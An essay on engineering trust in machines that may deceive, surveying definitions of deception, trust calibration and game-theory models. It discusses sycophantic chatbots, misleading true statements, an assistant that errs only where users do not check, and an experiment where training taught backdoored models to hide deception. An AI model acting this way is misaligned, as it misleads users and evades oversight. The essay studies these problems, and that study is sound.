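# Engineering trust between humans and machines when deception is poorly understood

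## What trust in a machine means and why deception matters to it

Trust in a machine is a person's willingness to depend on it when it could let them down. The idea that trust governs how people use automatic equipment goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan in the 1970s, and for decades this equipment was fairly simple: autopilots, ship navigation, and the controllers of factories and paper mills. Such machines break down or meet conditions their designers did not foresee. Programs that advise, converse and bargain, or the companies that make them, may also mislead the people who depend on them.

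Deception means causing or sustaining a false belief in someone in a way that serves some aim. Researchers disagree about whether the deceiver must intend the false belief. The disagreement matters in practice because people can hardly match their trust to how trustworthy a machine is without some idea of what dishonesty in a machine would look like.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability is the central part of this definition. A driver who follows a navigation app to a hospital appointment in an unfamiliar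 city is vulnerable because she cannot see the traffic ahead and will miss the appointment if the app sends her the wrong way. On her own street, she would lose nothing if the app made a mistake, so trust would not be involved.

Lee and See (2004) applied this work to machines in *Trust in automation*. Their review distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the behaviour of doing what the machine indicates or leaving a task to it. The driver may follow an app she doubts because she has no map, or trust the app but leave it off because she has no time to type in the address. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so how often people follow a machine's advice is only indirect evidence of how much they trust it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a cross-cultural study whose participants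 reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in the trusted party that would justify trust. Everett and colleagues insist on separating the qualities a system has from those people perceive in it. Engineers can build qualities into a system, but people have to infer them, often from limited cues, and can see qualities the system lacks or miss ones it has.

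Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine and how much trust it deserves. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the machine's capability on one axis and the person's trust on the other. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the line (overtrust), and falls short of it below the line (distrust). Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust is the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

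A person's trust can also be at the right level on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add resolution, meaning how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity, meaning whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A driver whose trust is highly specific would believe the app's distances but doubt its traffic reports, and would doubt them more during a storm. These are all properties of the user's trust, whereas model calibration is a property of the machine. An app that gives an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time is well calibrated if drivers arrive on time in 80 per cent of such cases, whether or not anyone trusts the figure.

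### Ability, honesty and goodwill

Earlier writers listed up to ten qualities that make a person worth trusting. Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three and pointed out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has much the same list. Lee and See then looked for the counterpart of each in automation.

| Ground of trust | Between people | Counterpart in automation | The driver's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Skill within a particular domain | Performance: what the machine does, and how reliably | Does the app know the roads? |
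| Honesty (integrity) | Adherence to principles the truster accepts, including a match between words and deeds | Process: whether the algorithms suit the situation and the user can understand them | Is the arrival time on the screen the one the software computed? |
| Goodwill (benevolence) | Wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit | Purpose: why the designers built the machine, and whether its use fits their intent | Did the software choose this route for her sake, or because a petrol chain pays for passing cars? |

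The three can vary separately. Mayer and colleagues imagine an employee choosing a mentor. A senior colleague may know the firm very well and have a spotless record, but feel no attachment to the employee and use a mistake the employee confides for the company's benefit. A kind colleague who knows little about the firm may do harm without meaning to.

They also deny that predictability amounts to trust. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody will risk bringing that manager any. The same applies to machines, where reliability figures are often the only evidence a user has. A navigation app that adds the same detour past the same petrol station every day would be predictable but not trustworthy.

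Deception calls both honesty and goodwill into question. Mayer and colleagues draw on Yale studies of persuasion from the 1950s for the idea that people judge a speaker partly by whether the speaker has a motive to lie. They link that motive to a lack of benevolence. The lie itself is a failure of integrity. Greater ability doesn't protect against deception and, if anything, makes a machine better at misleading people.

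These ideas became narrower, however, when they were applied to machines. In Lee and See's scheme, integrity becomes largely a question of whether the algorithms are suitable and intelligible, and benevolence a question of whether the machine is used as its designers intended. Neither question directly covers whether the display agrees with what the machine has computed, or whether the designers' intent favours the user. Lee and See saw part of the difficulty. Loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people, they wrote, but "automation lacks intentionality". They answered that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that operators who learn of those intentions will tend to trust it to do what it was built for. They report an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which a written description of a machine's purpose was enough to give operators high initial faith in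 it. A false description would presumably give operators the same faith.

Research on trust in automation had focused on the machine's ability. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray had operators supervise a simulated industrial process in two experiments. The operators' ratings of trust rested mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered trust significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the system's overall performance. Operators of a simulated plant have little reason to wonder about honesty, so these results show what people attend to when competence is in doubt, but they cannot show that honesty matters less.

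The accidents of the period also involved machine failure rather than deception. The crew of the Royal Majesty held a false belief about the ship's position, but nobody gained from that belief, and no part of the system operated in order to produce it. Measuring trust against capability made sense for equipment like that, and the practice has continued. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, still ask that a driver's trust in an automated car match the car's actual capabilities.

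Everett and colleagues think the emphasis suited early systems with limited functions but suits newer ones less well. They treat sincerity as a separate ground of trust, and argue that it matters more now that people use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which have a reputation for "lying" because they produce false statements. These statements may be plain errors rather than lies. A speaker can be honest without being truthful if it says what it takes to be true and does not try to mislead, but is wrong about the world.

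Error rates alone do not distinguish honest mistakes from deception. Suppose two navigation apps each choose a slow route one time in ten. The first app's mistakes are random, while the second's all lead past businesses that pay its maker. Judged by error rate, the apps are equally capable, but the driver has good reason to treat them differently, if only because the second app will make more mistakes as more businesses pay.

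### Trust or only reliance

Some philosophers hold that it is a mistake to speak of "trust in AI" because people can only rely on machines. *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Chen, 2021) sets out their argument before answering it. People feel betrayed when someone they trust fails them, but only disappointed when something they merely rely on fails. It would be odd, for example, to resent a computer for losing an important document. The difference arises because trusting someone involves expecting something of them and holding them responsible for it. On this view, machines cannot be trusted because they have no will, and therefore no goodwill, and cannot answer for what they do.

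Chen replies that people now plan around what AI systems will do in driving, medical diagnosis and lending, and that this leaves them exposed in ways that "mere reliance" describes badly. Chen concedes that exposure is not enough for trust, since people are exposed to tornadoes and do not resent them. Chen argues that AI systems differ from tornadoes in having derived intentionality, meaning that their states are directed at things in the world and get that directedness from the people who design and use them. This dependence on people is the argument's weak point, because a sceptic can accept it and still say that responsibility stays with those people. In that case, the driver's trust properly belongs to the company, and the app is only its instrument.

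Everett and colleagues set aside the philosophical question and ask how people actually treat machines. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is evidence about how people use the word, and their usage can be confused. It is still enough for research on trust to proceed, because the definition by Mayer and colleagues requires only that the truster *perceive* the other party as acting with volition. The philosophical dispute matters more when assigning blame. Everett and colleagues warn that talk of trustworthy machines can draw attention away from the duties of developers and regulators.

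### How deception entered the study of trust in machines

Computer scientists took up trust and deception together at a workshop on societies of agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, for instance to search, buy or negotiate. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rino Falcone, Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Yao-Hua Tan organised it in Minneapolis on 9 May 1998. In the call for papers, which Hettinga (1998) forwarded to a mailing list under the heading *DECEPTION, FRAUD and TRUST in AGENT SOCIETIES*, the organisers complained that most models of such agents assumed secure and reliable communication. Encryption can protect a message in transit, but it doesn't ensure that what a trading partner says about itself is true. The organisers wanted principled theories of trust and of deception, and were interested in a user's trust in a personal software assistant as well as trade between strangers.

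Two of the talks reported in *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi, 1999) show why the theories belong together. Robert Demolombe analysed trust in an information source using four properties. A source is sincere if it believes what it says, credible if what it believes is true, cooperative if it tells what it believes, and vigilant if it comes to believe whatever is true on the matter at hand.

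Suppose the driver's app shows a bridge as closed. If she assumes the app is sincere, she can infer that its data list the bridge as closed. To conclude that the bridge is closed, she must also assume the app is credible. If the app shows no closure, she can infer that the bridge is open by assuming that the app is vigilant enough to have registered a closure and cooperative enough to have shown it. Credibility and vigilance are matters of ability, while sincerity and cooperativeness are matters of honesty. If she reaches the river and finds the app was wrong, she learns that one of these assumptions was false, but not which one.

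The other talk, by Sadighi Firozabadi and Andrew Jones, examined trust from the liar's side. They analysed a deceitful act into three parts. The liar does not believe some proposition; gets the victim to believe that the liar has sent a certain message; and believes that the victim will take this message as sufficient evidence for the proposition. The third part is a belief about the victim's trust, and if it is mistaken, the attempt fails. Deception therefore succeeds only where trust already exists. So designers who increase people's trust in a machine without making the machine more honest also make it easier for anyone to deceive people through it.

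The workshop did not produce the second theory its organisers had asked for. The topic of trust attracted a large and varied group of participants, but only a few papers dealt with deception. Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi concluded that researchers mostly regarded deception as "a sort of game topic".

In a long abstract, *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, and later in a journal article, *Artificial liars* (2000), Castelfranchi predicted that computers would deceive people on purpose, sometimes for fraud or war and sometimes out of goodwill. Some of his examples were already familiar to engineers. A secure database may have to give an unauthorised user a false answer and a cover story, because a refusal would reveal that there is something to hide. A program that bids for its owner at auction should not disclose the highest price the owner would pay. His most troubling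 example is a personal assistant that misleads its user to protect the user's interests against their short-term preferences, much as a doctor may say little about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient.

These arguments rest on examples, which show that people would have reasons, some of them respectable, to build deceiving machines. The examples don't justify the "necessarily" in the title or indicate how common such machines would be.

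*Should My Agent Lie for Me?* (Sarkadi, Mei and Awad, 2023) restates three cases that Castelfranchi distinguished in *Artificial liars* and related work. An agent may deceive others for its owner, deceive on its own initiative, or deceive its owner. The driver's app would do the first if, at her request, it sent other drivers false reports of congestion to keep her road clear. It would do the second if its makers had set it only to earn high ratings and it began to show shorter journey times than it had computed, though nobody had asked it to. It would do the third if it overstated the journey time because she is always late, so that she left early and kept her appointment.

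The cases overlap because one is defined by who takes the initiative and the others by whom the deception serves or misleads. They also don't specify who the owner is. Castelfranchi's bidding program works for the person who uses it, whereas a company usually runs the navigation app and the driver only uses it. A detour past a petrol station that pays for it counts as deception *for* the owner if the company is the owner, and *of* the owner if the driver is. The difference matters little to the driver's trust, but it determines whether she should suspect the software or the firm.

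Castelfranchi and Tan (2002), in *The Role of Trust and Deception in Virtual Societies*, repeated the call for a theory covering both trust and deception. They observed that there were several theories of trust and "fewer on deception!" Their immediate concern was the reverse of the driver's, because they wanted artificial agents to be able to judge whether the humans they dealt with were deceiving them. Two decades later, Sarkadi and colleagues wrote that research on trust between humans and AI was extensive but had still mostly set deception aside.

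Three questions remain from that early work. What is deception when the deceiver may be a program with no intentions? Why does the lack of an answer make it so hard for people to trust a machine as much as it deserves, but no more? And what can engineers and regulators usefully build in the meantime for users who already depend on these machines?

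## Competing accounts of what deception is

One dictionary definition of deceiving is causing someone to believe what is false. This applies easily to machines because it sets no conditions on the deceiver, but it applies just as easily to a lamp that makes a white wall look red and to a speaker who passes on a mistake in good faith. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) uses cases like these to show that the definition is too broad.

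Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have narrowed the definition of deception by adding a condition that separates it from error, such as an intention, a benefit to the deceiver or a broken expectation. They disagree on which condition to add, and many researchers leave the question open. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) cites a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39 per cent of which gave no formal definition of deception.

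### A list of ways to mislead

In 1977, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan classified deception by its effect on the victim's beliefs. A person can acquire a false belief, keep one she would otherwise have given up, lose a true belief, or fail to gain one. The deceiver can cause or allow each of these, which makes eight forms of deception. A navigation app could cause a driver to acquire a false belief by showing an open bridge as closed. It could allow her to keep one by showing no toll on a toll road she already assumes is free.

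Chisholm and Feehan's list is useful because it covers omissions as well as false statements. A machine that controls what appears on a screen can easily mislead by leaving things out, and a designer who checks only for false statements will miss this. As a definition, however, the list is too broad. It allows deception to be unintentional, so it includes every honest mistake that somebody believes.

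One account of deception includes keeping people ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from believing it is Riga. With a machine, whether an omission causes ignorance or a false belief can depend on what the user expects. If a driver knows her map app shows only some petrol stations, leaving one out keeps her ignorant of it. If she assumes the map is complete, the same omission leads her to believe no station is there.

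### The intentional account

The traditional definition also requires the deceiver to cause the false belief on purpose, while knowing or believing that it is false. This excludes honest mistakes and explains why people resent a deceiver but not an out-of-date map. It also separates deceiving from lying. Lying requires making a statement one believes to be false, whether or not anyone believes it. Deceiving requires that someone actually be misled, which can be done by packing a suitcase to suggest a trip, wearing a borrowed police uniform or saying something true.

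Later refinements of the definition matter for machines. Thomas Carson's version requires only that the deceiver not believe what he gets the other person to believe. It therefore counts Michael as deceiving Gertrude if he persuades her that a dangerous bridge is safe while having no opinion on the matter himself. A language model that produced reassuring text about the bridge without any belief about its safety would resemble Michael in this respect, though it would still need an intention. Mahon adds that the deceiver must cause the belief by producing evidence. Someone who writes a book purporting to prove that vampires exist therefore deceives the readers it convinces, while a surgeon who implants the same belief by operating on a patient's brain does not deceive the patient.

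*Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* (Sarkadi, 2024) adapts the account to AI. It defines deception as an intentional process in which one agent, to achieve an ulterior goal, makes another believe something that the first believes is false. Sarkadi calls this definition functional, but it requires intention, so it is a version of the intentional account. It suits the systems Sarkadi has in mind, which would represent what other agents believe and want (theory of mind) and plan their messages accordingly. Sarkadi excludes scripted chatbots and programs that produce sentences with no sense of their meaning. Whether today's language models are such programs is disputed, so the definition is hardest to apply to the machines that most people use.

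The evidence for an intention is also hard to interpret. Some researchers treat the reasoning that a model writes out before answering as a sign of what it intends. Boyuan Chen, Sitong Fang, Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, are unsure whether such text amounts to genuine intention. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, points out that critics accuse robots of misleading people about, among other things, whether they have intentions, beliefs and desires.

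Castelfranchi, who predicted that computers would deceive on purpose, had already worked out a broader version with the linguist Isabella Poggi. *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008) says that one agent deceives another if it has the goal of keeping the other from knowing a truth relevant to the other's own goals, hides this goal, and uses some means to achieve it. Hiding the goal distinguishes deception from irony, in which the speaker wants the listener to notice that the words are untrue. The relevance condition excludes trivial cases, such as a customer who ate a hot dog but tells the cashier it was a hamburger when the two cost the same.

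In this theory, a goal is any state that regulates what an agent does or how it looks, so a conscious plan, a biological function and a machine's target all count as goals. This breadth creates a new problem, because Poggi and colleagues measure truth by what the deceiver believes for conscious deceivers and by how the world is for animals, but don't settle which standard applies to a machine.

### Reading intention from behaviour

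Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that keeps intention but tests for it in an agent's behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of the chance events, decisions and pay-offs in a situation, with arrows showing what influences what. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

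1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. This is the case if the agent would be content with the other policy as long as the outcome was going to happen anyway.

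The paper's example is a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats. T sees S's choice and decides whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

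In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. A weak S scores 2 by defending, but would score only 1 by retreating, because T would attack. T sees S defend every time, and holding back is the right choice nine times in ten.

Now suppose that S is weak. All three conditions then hold. T holds back, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S defends in order to prevent an attack, because a weak S would retreat and score 3 instead of 2 if T were certain to hold back regardless. S does not count as believing that it is strong, since it would defend either way.

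This definition's main advantage is that a computer can apply it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks every possible setting of a small game for deception, but they warn that such a search may become intractable in larger problems. There is also no agreed diagram of a conversation between a chatbot and its user for such a program to search.

Defining belief by behaviour also has odd results. By the same test, a weak S that has just observed its own weakness doesn't believe that it is weak, because it would have defended anyway. The three conditions also don't require S to have caused the false belief. Suppose a driver sets out early both because she wrongly thinks a pharmacy closes at five and because her app shows her a true traffic warning. The app has no data on pharmacies and shows the warning to get her moving. The conditions hold for her belief about the pharmacy, but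 the app has not deceived her about it.

### The functional account

Biologists need a concept of deception that does not require the deceiver to have a mind. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, for example, imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Biologists usually call a signal deceptive if it misinforms and harms its receiver and benefits its sender.

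The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the first part precise. The information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂ [ P(q given m) / P(q) ]

where P(q) is the probability of the state before the message, and P(q given m) its probability afterwards. A message misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain or lowers the probability of the one that does. Suppose the chance of a clear road is 40 per cent, and a green line on the driver's app raises it to 80 per cent. The line carries log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit of information in favour of a clear road. If the road is jammed, that is misinformation.

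In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) accept that deception requires misinformation but deny that it must benefit the deceiver or harm the victim. People tell white lies that help the listener, and in experiments some people tell a lie that leaves them slightly worse off if it helps someone else a lot. If these are cases of deception, neither condition is essential. Artiga and Paternotte found no animal examples of deception that harms the deceiver or helps its target, and rely on imagined ones. They also point out that camouflage deceives without sending any signal.

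Their own definition rests on function, meaning the effect that explains why a thing exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they exist because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. A state is deceptive if its function is to misinform someone or keep information from them, and it succeeds. This separates deception from error without mentioning pay-offs. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a shadow for a predator and gives the alarm misinforms its group, but alarm calls exist because they are usually accurate. Human deception fits the same definition, because an intention to mislead can give a statement its function. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends the idea to people who mislead without intending to, if misleading is the function of what they do.

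The account applies readily to trained machines. Suppose human raters score a chatbot's answers, and answers that mislead the raters earn higher scores. Training will then preserve those answers because they mislead, so misleading will be their function, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

On Artiga and Paternotte's account, whether a signal is deceptive depends on its history, which is hard to establish. They hold that if a sudden mutation made some animals misuse a signal, the result would be a collective error until selection began to favour it for its effect. By the same reasoning, the first time a chatbot gave a particular misleading answer, it would be an error, but the same answer would be deception once training had reinforced it, and a user cannot tell the two apart. They also leave open what misinformation is. They regard this as a virtue because it makes their definition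 compatible with several theories of misinformation, but anyone who applies the definition still has to choose one.

Boyuan Chen and colleagues call an AI's signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the signaller's, acts rationally on that belief, and so brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit. They want to avoid assumptions about a model's mind, yet their definition still refers to what the signaller believes. The definition also depends on what counts as a benefit to a program. Their examples include continued use and favourable evaluations, which may benefit the company more obviously than the model.

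On a more practical account, an error counts as deception when it becomes more likely as its pay-off rises, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver believes and does. Researchers can test for all three conditions without deciding whether the machine intends anything.

### Deception without a deceiver's intention

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) approach deception from the perspective of the person who holds the false belief. Their main case is Paro, a furry robot seal that comforts older people. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper see no deception in its use because its makers did not intend anyone to mistake it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that if its movements lead someone to believe it has feelings, that person is deceived whatever the makers intended. They compare Paro to the baby dolls that carers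 give to people with dementia. Manufacturers designed the dolls as toys, but some patients believe they are real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them.

The argument is meant to protect people, since a patient who neglects her family for a robot suffers the same loss whether the designer was cynical or kind. Sharkey and Sharkey therefore judge how wrong a deception is by its likely effects on individuals and society. In *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, Sætra (2021) also focuses on the person deceived, and worries that deceptive robots could damage the habits of trust that human cooperation depends on.

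This approach no longer separates deception from error. A patient may believe a doll is alive more because of her illness than because of anything about the doll. Counting such beliefs as deception can identify people who need protection, but it reveals little about whether the doll's maker is honest.

*Digital media and the banalization of deception* (Natale, 2024) goes further and drops the requirement that people be fooled. Natale uses "banal deception" for effects that designers build into how a medium ordinarily works. For example, cinema makes still pictures appear to move, and voice assistants' human-sounding voices prompt social responses. Users of the companion chatbot Replika can become strongly attached to it even though they know it is software.

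These examples show that a design can change how people behave without changing what they believe, which matters for studying reliance. But if cinema counts as deceptive, calling an interface deceptive gives users no particular reason to distrust it. "Influence" would be the clearer word for this effect on behavior.

### What a robot can deceive people about

Danaher also does not require conscious intention, but keeps a condition that excludes mere error. In this account, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end of the robot or of someone behind it. The signal can be a sentence, a gesture or a face.

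Danaher then divides robot deception by its subject:

- External state deception concerns the outside world. A diagnostic robot might exaggerate an illness to sell treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks, such as sight in a robot with painted eyes.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away while a concealed camera goes on recording.

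Danaher finds hidden state deception the most troubling and compares it to betrayal. More controversially, Danaher denies that superficial state deception is usually deception. People cannot look inside their partners' minds and must judge love by behaviour. If a robot's affectionate behaviour is complete and consistent, Danaher argues, people have the same kind of evidence for its affection and should treat that affection as genuine for ethical purposes. Danaher doesn't think biology or having a brain should outweigh such evidence. Some people function normally with much less brain tissue than usual, and nobody concludes that their feelings are false.

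The argument is weak because it treats behaviour as equally good evidence in people and in machines. Affectionate behaviour is good evidence in people partly because it is hard to fake for years. A company can build a robot to display affection because customers respond to it, and the robot would then do so whether or not it felt any. Danaher's advice offers some protection. He says users should ask whose motives a robot's signals serve, as Roxane should have asked in *Cyrano de Bergerac*, where one man wrote the love letters that another presented as his own.

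### Five cases compared

The table shows how these accounts apply to five cases, assuming that the user, or the opponent in poker, forms the relevant false belief.

| Case | Chisholm and Feehan's list | Intentional account | Ward's definition | Functional account | Sharkey and Sharkey | Danaher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error: a chatbot gives a wrong date found in its training data | Yes | No | No, if it also acts as though the date were right | No | Yes | No |
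| Sycophancy: a chatbot praises a weak business plan because training rewarded approval | Yes | Only if it intends the false belief | Yes, if it would criticise the plan were approval certain | Yes, if praise earned approval by misleading | Yes | Yes |
| Poker bluff: a program bets heavily on a weak hand | Yes | Yes, if programs can have intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes, but harmless | No, because players expect bluffs |
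| Display of affection: a care robot acts lovingly | Yes | Not by the robot, but perhaps by its designer | No, if the display is fixed | Yes, if its makers built it to create the belief | Yes | Usually no |
| True but misleading statement: asked if a car has crashed, a sales chatbot replies that it passed inspection | Yes | Yes, if it intends the false belief | Yes, if it chose the reply to win the sale | Yes, if such replies persist because they mislead | Yes | Yes |

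The wrong date gives the user reason to doubt the chatbot's ability, at least on that subject, but not its honesty. The user can expect its other mistakes not to favor any particular direction, so checking a second source will catch many of them.

Sycophancy biases a chatbot's mistakes towards what the user hopes to hear. The owner of the business plan should discount the chatbot's praise much more than its criticism, and would learn more by presenting the plan as someone else's. She can still trust it where it has no sign of her preferences. The accounts disagree about this case because they depend on facts about training that she cannot see, but her best response is much the same under all of them.

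The poker program's bluff gives an opponent no reason to distrust the program outside the game, because the opponent accepted rules that permit bluffing. But the bluff does show that the program can mislead effectively, which would matter if its maker sold the same system for negotiating with customers.

A patient can take comfort in a care robot's affectionate manner without relying on the robot to put her interests first. That manner is not evidence of goodwill in the company that sells the robot, so she or her family should find out who receives its recordings before she confides in it.

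The accounts are most useful to the car buyer, because the chatbot's reply would pass a check for truthfulness. Philosophers call a true but misleading statement like this a palter. It gives the buyer reason to trust what the chatbot literally states but not what it implies. She should repeat her question and insist on a yes or no.

### Whether people can tell

Research on human conversation suggests that people are poorly equipped to make these judgements as they talk. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something in the situation makes them suspicious. Poggi and colleagues offer an explanation for such a default. If everybody usually deceived, nobody could trust anyone, and people would lose the advantage of exchanging information. Speakers would lose too, because listeners could no longer work out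 what the speakers wanted.

People are credulous, and they are also poor at spotting liars. According to Sarkadi, researchers broadly agree that people who rely on cues such as facial expressions detect deception only slightly better than chance. Theories differ on why. One is that lying takes no more mental effort than telling the truth. Another is that lying can strain the speaker and produce telltale signs, but skilled communicators suppress them.

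These findings about people deceiving people apply only partly to machines. Users probably believe machines by default too, at least programs that converse fluently, because the listener is still human. But they have less justification for doing so. Believing by default works among people because most speakers have reasons to be truthful, including the need to be believed next time. A chatbot's output is subject to similar pressure only if its training or its maker's interests provide it. Natale objects that truth-default theory treats deception as an exception that may be discovered, whereas everyday interfaces can mislead so routinely that nothing arouses suspicion.

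People's poor record of detecting lies probably carries over to machines, and may get worse. A written answer offers no face or voice to study, and a model can produce false sentences as smoothly as true ones. In other ways, machines are easier to examine than people. A user can ask a chatbot the same question ten times in different words, and engineers can inspect its internal workings. Levine's theory gives more weight to what someone says in a given context than to how they say it. For users of machines, that means comparing an answer with independent facts and asking who gains if they believe it.

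### Whether managing the risk requires a theory

In a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues argued that the danger can be managed without settling whether AI systems have beliefs and goals. For them, it is enough that a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human, and that this behaviour causes harm. This position has merit, because regulators would have to wait a long time for philosophers to agree about intention, and the harm to a misled user doesn't depend on the answer. Starace and colleagues similarly classify research on deceptive AI by the damage it could do rather than by what the researchers intend, as biologists do with dangerous microbes.

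One reason to distinguish deception from hallucination, the production of unfounded content, is that they have different causes and so need different remedies. Boyuan Chen and colleagues recommend better data and model design for hallucination, and adversarial tests, causal experiments and governance for deception. Similarly, better maps would improve a navigation app that makes random errors, but not one that is equally inaccurate because businesses pay its maker.

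The wrong remedy can also make matters worse. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden deceptive behaviour into language models and then tried to remove it. Adversarial training, which penalises a model for bad behaviour on inputs meant to provoke it, taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. The result shows that a harmful pattern can disappear from view while its cause remains, but not how often this would happen in ordinary products, because the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

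Park and colleagues also rely on some theory. They define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. To apply this definition, an investigator must find out what outcome the system's behaviour serves, which is close to the question at the centre of the functional account. Their argument does succeed against the demand for a theory of machine minds. If an app's slow routes all lead past certain businesses, a regulator can warn the public about it or take it off the market on that evidence alone. Repairing the app, however, requires discovering the payments behind those routes.

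## Game-theory models of trust in a machine that may mislead

A regulator who compares thousands of journeys may notice that a navigation app's slow routes all pass certain businesses. A driver sees only her own journeys, and judges the app mostly by how often it was right when she happened to check. That record is good evidence if the app's errors are random, but much weaker evidence if they depend on whether anyone is checking.

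Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide. It suits this problem because it treats a machine's messages as moves in a game by a party with something to gain. That party may be the program or the company behind it, and the mathematics doesn't require settling whether programs have intentions. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) recommends this approach for computer security, where models have often treated trust as a quantity to estimate and overlooked opponents who try to manipulate it.

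### Why a good record is not enough

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 90 right, and a user checks half of each assistant's answers. The first assistant errs at random, so she checks about five of its ten wrong answers. The second errs only on answers she doesn't check.

| Assistant | Right on the 50 checked answers | Right on the 50 unchecked answers | Errors the user never finds |
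|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 90% | 90% | 5 |
| Errs only where nobody checks | 100% | 80% | 10 |

If the user matches her trust to the record, she will trust the second assistant more, although it leaves her with twice as many undiscovered errors. Her estimate is also wrong for the answers she hasn't checked, which are the only ones she needs to take on trust. She expects no errors in them, but the assistant gets one in five wrong.

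Checking more answers does not improve a user's estimate of an assistant's accuracy if the errors still avoid the checks. If she checked 80 of 100 answers and all ten errors were among the other 20, she would see a perfect record even though half the answers she took on trust were wrong. Unpredictable checking works much better. If she tossed a coin after each answer to decide whether to check it, the chance of missing all ten errors would be 1 in 1,024.

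A machine can make errors mainly where users don't check, even if it isn't designed to deceive them. If users always check an assistant's sums but never its citations, a company that fixes errors in response to complaints will correct the sums and leave the errors in the citations.

An adviser can also choose when to mislead. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person deciding whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but may at some point benefit from using that reputation to deceive. One would therefore expect a long run of good advice both from an honest adviser and from a dishonest one who is waiting for a decision worth lying about.

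### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't in itself change anyone's pay-off. In *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) sets out the extreme cases. If the sender and the receiver want the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If their interests are directly opposed, or if the sender wants one particular action whatever the facts are, the messages carry no useful information. A chatbot that earns its maker a commission on every car sold would recommend every car, so a buyer would learn nothing from its recommendation.

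Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens between these extremes. Their model can be applied to the navigation app. Let ω be the congestion on the main road, from 0 (clear) to 1 (blocked), with every value equally likely. Only the app's maker knows ω. The driver wants her estimate, a, to equal ω. The maker takes money from a petrol station on the detour, and does best if she overestimates the congestion by an amount b, the bias. The pay-offs are

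Driver: −(a − ω)²

Maker: −(a − ω − b)²

The app cannot simply report ω. If the driver believed every figure, the maker would add b to each one. If she learned to subtract b, the maker would have a reason to add more. In equilibrium, the app reports only which broad category ω falls into.

With a bias of 0.12, the app can use at most two informative messages, "light" for congestion below 0.26 and "heavy" for anything above. The driver responds to each message with the midpoint of its range, 0.13 or 0.63. When congestion is exactly 0.26, the maker wants her to believe it is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it has no preference between the messages. Below that point it prefers "light" and above it "heavy", so it has no incentive to send the wrong message.

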